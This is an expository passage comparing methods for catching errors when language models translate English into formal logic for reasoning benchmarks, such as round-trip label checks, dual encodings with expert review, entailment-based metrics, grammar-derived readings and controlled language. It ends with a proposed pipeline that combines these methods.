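Careful readers can find errors like the one in Buster's premises, but reading thousands of problems takes a long time, and ordinary software finds only some errors. A parser or prover rejects a formula with a missing bracket. But as Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, it accepts one with the wrong quantifier, connective or predicate, because that formula is still well formed. They fine-tuned small models to translate English into logic and tested them on datasets including ProverQA. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters wrote formulas that the prover could run for 70.4% of the ProverQA problems. These formulas gave the right label for only 43.0% of all the problems, so almost four in ten of the translations that ran led to a wrong label.

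### Translating the English back into logic

QMFOL, the generator with adjustable depth and width, uses a round-trip check. DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning on, receives all the formulas of a problem together with a topic such as "university". It chooses what kind of thing the problem is about, gives each predicate a meaning, and writes one English sentence for each formula. The model is instructed to choose meanings that are positive and independent of one another. The same model then translates the English back into formulas, using a new list of predicates drawn from the text. Vampire computes the label from these new formulas. If this label matches the intended one, the program keeps the problem. If not, the model writes the English again, and after a set number of failures the program discards the problem.

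The check compares only labels, and sets of premises with different meanings can have the same label. In Sawyer's problem, for example, it would detect the omission of "but not both" from premise 5 (musician or poet), because the label would change to Uncertain. It would not detect the same omission from premise 8 (skilled at dancing or a musician), because the label would still be True.

Which errors the check can find depends on the intended label. The table assumes that the goal itself is translated correctly and that the premises remain consistent:

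| Intended label | A premise loses content | A premise gains content |
|---|---|---|
| True or False | The label may change to Uncertain. | The label stays the same. |
| Uncertain | The label stays the same. | The label may change to True or False. |

A third of the problems in QMFOL's benchmark are labeled Uncertain, and for these problems the check cannot detect when a premise has lost content.

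If the back-translation is accurate, a problem that passes has the correct label even if its text doesn't match its formulas, because both support the same answer. The mismatch can still make the stored proof or the reasoning depth wrong. The problem about Paola, in which one sentence gives away the answer, would probably pass, because its literal text also supports the label True.

The label can be wrong if two translation errors cancel out, which is more likely when one model translates in both directions. For example, GPT-5 Nano misread the "or" as inclusive in Michelle's rule about everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults". A model that had written this sentence to express an exclusive or might also read it as exclusive when translating it back into logic. The problem would then pass, even though other readers would understand the rule differently.

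Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that errors can cancel out. They read 50 random problems and found no inconsistencies. By the calculation used earlier for ProverQA's sample of 60, this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, or almost 170 of the 2,880 problems.

Zheng and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V3.2 on the benchmark. Any text that it misread badly enough to change the label was sent back for rewriting, so the finished problems suit how it interprets text. Three other models scored higher despite any advantage this gave DeepSeek. Repeating the check with a translator from another company would show how many problems depend on DeepSeek's interpretation. The choice of translator also affects the cost. In preliminary trials, GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B often departed from the meanings assigned to the predicates, and many problems needed several attempts.

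### Comparing two encodings

*HyperLogic*, the Chinese benchmark, uses two different models to translate each problem into logic. Its problems begin as text, so there is no original formula to compare the translations with. Undergraduates who had taken logic courses wrote 228 short problems on subjects such as travel planning, course selection and people who always lie or always tell the truth. Language models then made these problems harder, without working out the answers. One model planned the changes, two others wrote the new background and questions, and a fourth reviewed their work. This produced 195 problems with 922 questions, and a harder set of 100 problems with one question each.

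Only then did GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translate the finished text into a formal model that a solver could run. They worked separately and come from different companies, but they received the same instructions and the same modeling library. A human logic expert, assisted by another AI agent, compared both encodings with the text. The table shows what the expert found, as a percentage of the questions in each group:

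| Expert's finding | Answers first agreed | Answers first disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Both encodings correct | 58.7 | – |
| One encoding needed correction | – | 81.1 |
| Both encodings needed correction | 27.0 | 5.3 |
| Same answer in different notation | – | 9.5 |
| Ambiguous text | 14.3 | 4.2 |

Differing answers reliably indicated a problem, but matching answers were only weak evidence that there was none. Both encodings contained faults in 27.0% of the questions with matching answers, and the text had more than one reasonable reading in another 14.3%. These figures count faulty encodings, not wrong answers, so some of the matching answers may still have been right.

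Two models can make the same mistake because they learned from similar text or because the shared instructions lead them to the same misreading. Agreement between models would be even weaker evidence for a benchmark like ProverQA, which has only three labels. Many *HyperLogic* questions ask for a list or an exact number, and a small error usually changes the answer. In one of the harder problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a program that applied a limit on frozen funds only if there was an early payment. The program counted 63,092 possible cases instead of 55,002.

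The expert review includes two tests that do not rely on agreement. Take the sentence "The museum admits only people who have a ticket or are members":

- **Missing rules:** The program lists situations that the encoding allows, and a checker looks for a sentence in the text that forbids them. If the encoding lets in someone with neither a ticket nor a membership, it has lost a rule.
- **Invented rules:** The program removes one rule from the encoding and looks at the situations that this newly allows. If they include a member with a ticket, whom the text does not exclude, the encoding's "or" was too strict.

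Concrete situations are easier to judge than a page of formulas. This review is expensive because every problem needs two strong models and an expert's time. It can also miss errors, since the expert can misread a problem the same way both models do.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also took the finished test, and came first and second on the main set, at least 16 points ahead of the other five models. The reference answers come from corrected versions of these two models' own encodings. The scores alone cannot rule out that this helped them, though they may simply be better at reasoning.

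### Testing what a translation entails

An equivalence test gives only a yes or no, so it does not show what is wrong with a translation. Suo and Emami (2026) developed a metric called SIV (Structural Inference Verification) that breaks the comparison into small tests. It starts from a reference formula assumed to be correct and derives statements that a good translation must entail, to detect lost content, and statements that it must not entail, to detect added content. Vampire checks each statement against the reference before the metric uses it.

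For "Every car has a black, round wheel", the tests include:

| Statement | Must the translation entail it? |
|---|---|
| For every car, there is a wheel. | yes |
| For every car, there is a black wheel. | yes |
| For every car, there is a round wheel. | yes |
| For every car, there is a wheel that it has. | yes |
| Every car has a black, round wheel. | yes |
| Everything has a black, round wheel. | no |

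If a translation entails a of the n required statements and b of the forbidden ones, its score is 2a / (a + n + b). A translation that leaves out "black" entails three of the five required statements and none of the forbidden ones, so it scores 6/8, or 0.75. Both failed tests mention the color, which shows where the error is.

Metrics that compare the form of two formulas can miss serious errors. Suo and Emami pair the FOLIO sentence "Holding companies hold several companies" with a translation in which every holding company holds every company. Smatch++, which compares formulas as graphs, scores this translation 0.94 out of 1, while SIV scores it 0.67. In a test with 1,865 deliberately altered formulas, SIV ranked the original above the altered version more than 99% of the time for each of six kinds of error.

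The results on real translations are less decisive. Suo and Emami had Qwen2.5-7B translate 150 FOLIO sentences once and GPT-4.1 translate them twice, with and without a list of the reference predicates. Of the 450 translations, 434 were readable as formulas. A language model from another family screened these for errors, and an expert judged 121 of them, including all those the model had flagged. Only the screening model judged the other 313.

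This audit found 29 errors. In 14 of them, the translation used different predicates from the reference, which SIV is designed to flag instead of scoring. The other 15 were errors in the logic. SIV gave a perfect score to one of these translations, which had turned "if" into "if and only if". The translation entailed every required statement and none of the forbidden ones, because the forbidden list did not cover this change. Adding a test for it lowered the score to 0.89.

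To compare metrics, Suo and Emami used the 185 translations whose predicates matched the reference. SIV scored a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen incorrect one 84.1% of the time, compared with 81.4% for Smatch++. Only ten of the 185 were incorrect, so this difference could be due to chance. SIV separated serious errors from correct translations more clearly, with average scores of 0.20 and 0.80.

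The audit also found faults in 16 of the 150 reference formulas. A metric based on a reference penalizes good translations when the reference is wrong. This problem matters less for ProverQA, whose labels come from the stored formulas. One could ask a model to translate each ProverQA sentence back into logic, using the stored predicate names, and then apply SIV's tests. The tests would detect a lost "but not both" in a fact like Sawyer's premise 5, because an inclusive "or" does not entail the exclusive "or" in the reference.

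SIV would probably miss a translation that makes an inclusive "or" exclusive. Suppose the reference is that Nora plays the violin or sings, or both, and the translation is that she does exactly one. The translation entails the reference, but it entails none of the stronger statements that SIV would derive, which include "Nora plays the violin", "Nora sings" and "Nora does both". ProverQA would therefore need an extra test for this error.

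Building the tests takes about a third of a second per reference, and scoring a translation takes 67 milliseconds on one processor core. Matching predicates is a larger obstacle than computing time. When the models could choose their own predicate names, 71 to 78% of the translations used some names that differed from the reference. When GPT-4.1 received the reference names, all of its predicates matched.

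### Deriving the possible readings from a grammar

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use a hand-built grammar of English in place of a reference formula. The grammar produces the possible structures of a sentence, and a fixed program turns them into formulas. "Every student saw a teacher", for example, has two readings:

- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Teacher(y) ∧ Saw(x, y))): each student saw some teacher, perhaps a different one.
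- ∃y (Teacher(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Saw(x, y))): there is one teacher whom every student saw.

Z3 then tests whether the formula is equivalent to any of these readings. If it is, FOL-Proof certifies the formula. It rejects the formula only if it has searched all the readings it can handle and none matches. If it cannot complete the search or analyze the sentence, it gives no verdict. No language model is involved in the decision, so there is no risk that a translator and a judge share the same habits.

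Clark and Katz built a test of 2,000 sentence-formula pairs with seven to ten predicates each. Half of the formulas were correct, and each of the others contained one deliberate error. FOL-Proof judged all 2,000 correctly. When asked to judge the formulas directly, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, accepted 98.8% of the correct ones but rejected only 49.9% of the faulty ones.

They also tried a round-trip check that used small models to translate each formula into English and back, then tested whether the result was equivalent to the original formula. On these long sentences, it accepted only 0.9% of the correct formulas. On shorter ProofWriter sentences, it accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the faulty ones. The check starts from the formula, so a faulty formula can pass even though it does not match the original sentence. In QMFOL, solvers read the English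 produced by the round trip, so the low rejection rate does not apply. The failure on long sentences is more relevant because it shows how many good texts the check can reject when the translator is weak.

FOL-Proof's main drawback is the number of sentences it cannot judge. It certified 77.8% of ProofWriter's own reference formulas and gave no verdict on the rest. Clark and Katz allowed a reasoning program to answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every translated sentence for that question. The program's answers were all correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions. Each dataset also needs its own conversion rules, which the researchers wrote with a language model's help and tested partly on the benchmarks themselves.

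FOL-Proof was not tested on ProverQA, whose wording is freer. It does not match synonyms, so it could not link "skilled at dancing" in Sawyer's premise 8 to a predicate called "good dance skills". A certificate shows only that the grammar allows a reading. In five cases, FOL-Proof accepted "no A is P" as the meaning of a sentence of the form "Some A is not P", which few speakers would intend. If the grammar allowed both readings of "either … or", FOL-Proof would certify either formula for Michelle's rule. It would be more useful for a benchmark to compute the label under every reading and reject any problem whose label changes.

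### Restricting the language

A generator can avoid most translation errors by restricting how sentences can be worded. In LogicSkills, Rabern and colleagues build each sentence and its formula together from the same rules, so no language model has to translate between them. Every formula has one version in controlled English and another in nonsense words, most of them from Lewis Carroll. For example, "A human chased a donkey that chased it" becomes "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it".

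Z3 confirms that the premises of each argument can all be true together, that one conclusion follows from them, and that five similar conclusions do not. It also marks many of the models' answers. If a model translates a sentence into logic, any formula equivalent to the stored one counts as correct.

The benchmark has 1,500 problems of three kinds. Models translate a sentence into logic, choose the conclusion that follows from some premises, or construct a countermodel to an invalid argument. The table gives percent accuracy for o3, which has built-in reasoning, and two models that Rabern and colleagues class as conventional:

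| Model | Choosing a conclusion | Constructing a countermodel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2 | 13.3 |
| o3 | 98.8 | 98.7 |

o3 scored 95.3% on translation into logic. Across all the models, about half of the wrong translations were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, an error that a parser cannot detect.

Models did about as well with nonsense words as with English words. On average, they chose the right conclusion 83.0% of the time in English and 84.4% in nonsense words, and they translated 70.7% of the sentences correctly in English and 69.2% in nonsense words. These models therefore did not rely much on the meaning of the English words. Common knowledge may matter more in ProverQA, whose rules are meant to be plausible.

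Controlled language is also easy for a model to learn. After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, Llama 3.2 3B translated 95.0% of the English sentences correctly, up from 8.3%. Translating better did not help it choose conclusions.

Nonsense words would prevent errors like the one about Mersenne numbers, but they would not make "either … or" any clearer, so a generator also needs fixed wording for each connective. These restrictions reduce variety. LogicSkills uses a logic with only two variables, and its sentences have the uniformity that Qi and colleagues wanted to avoid when they had a language model write ProverQA's text.

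### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip that compares labels | mismatches that change the label | mismatches that leave the label unchanged, and ambiguous wording read as the writer intended | at least two translations of every problem |
| Two encodings with expert review | errors by one model, and many that both share | misreadings shared by both models and the expert | two strong models and an expert's time |
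| Tests of what a translation entails | lost or added content in a single sentence | additions that no test covers | a correct reference formula and matching predicates |
| Readings from a grammar | formulas that match no grammatical reading | unlikely but grammatical readings | conversion rules for each dataset, and many sentences without a verdict |
| Controlled language | prevents errors instead of finding them | faults in the generator's own rules | natural wording |

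These methods could work together on a benchmark like ProverQA. The following procedure is a proposal, and none of the studies above tested it:

1. The generator uses fixed phrases for the connectives, such as "or both" and "but not both", and the language model chooses only the remaining words.
2. Two models from other companies translate each sentence back into logic. They receive the stored predicate names but not the stored formulas.
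3. A prover tests whether each translation is equivalent to the stored formula, then checks the consistency of the premises and the label.
4. An expert reads every sentence for which both translations differ from the stored formula, and a random sample of the others.

Comparing formulas sentence by sentence would show if a translation had dropped "but not both" from premise 8 of Sawyer's problem, which comparing labels would miss, but it would also raise more false alarms. The hard ProverQA problems that Canoğlu and Qara used have about 18 premises on average. A translator that gets 95.3% of sentences right, as o3 did in LogicSkills, would translate all 18 correctly only 42% of the time if its errors were independent. Two such translators would both be wrong about the same sentence in about 4% of problems if their errors were also independent of each other. The audit in *HyperLogic* suggests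 that the two translators' errors would not be independent, so the real figure would probably be higher.

In Buster's problem, both translators would probably read "but not necessarily both" as an inclusive or, and the expert would see the sentence. The missing premise that Buster is a dog could still go unnoticed, because translators who used only the stored predicate names would probably leave it out too.
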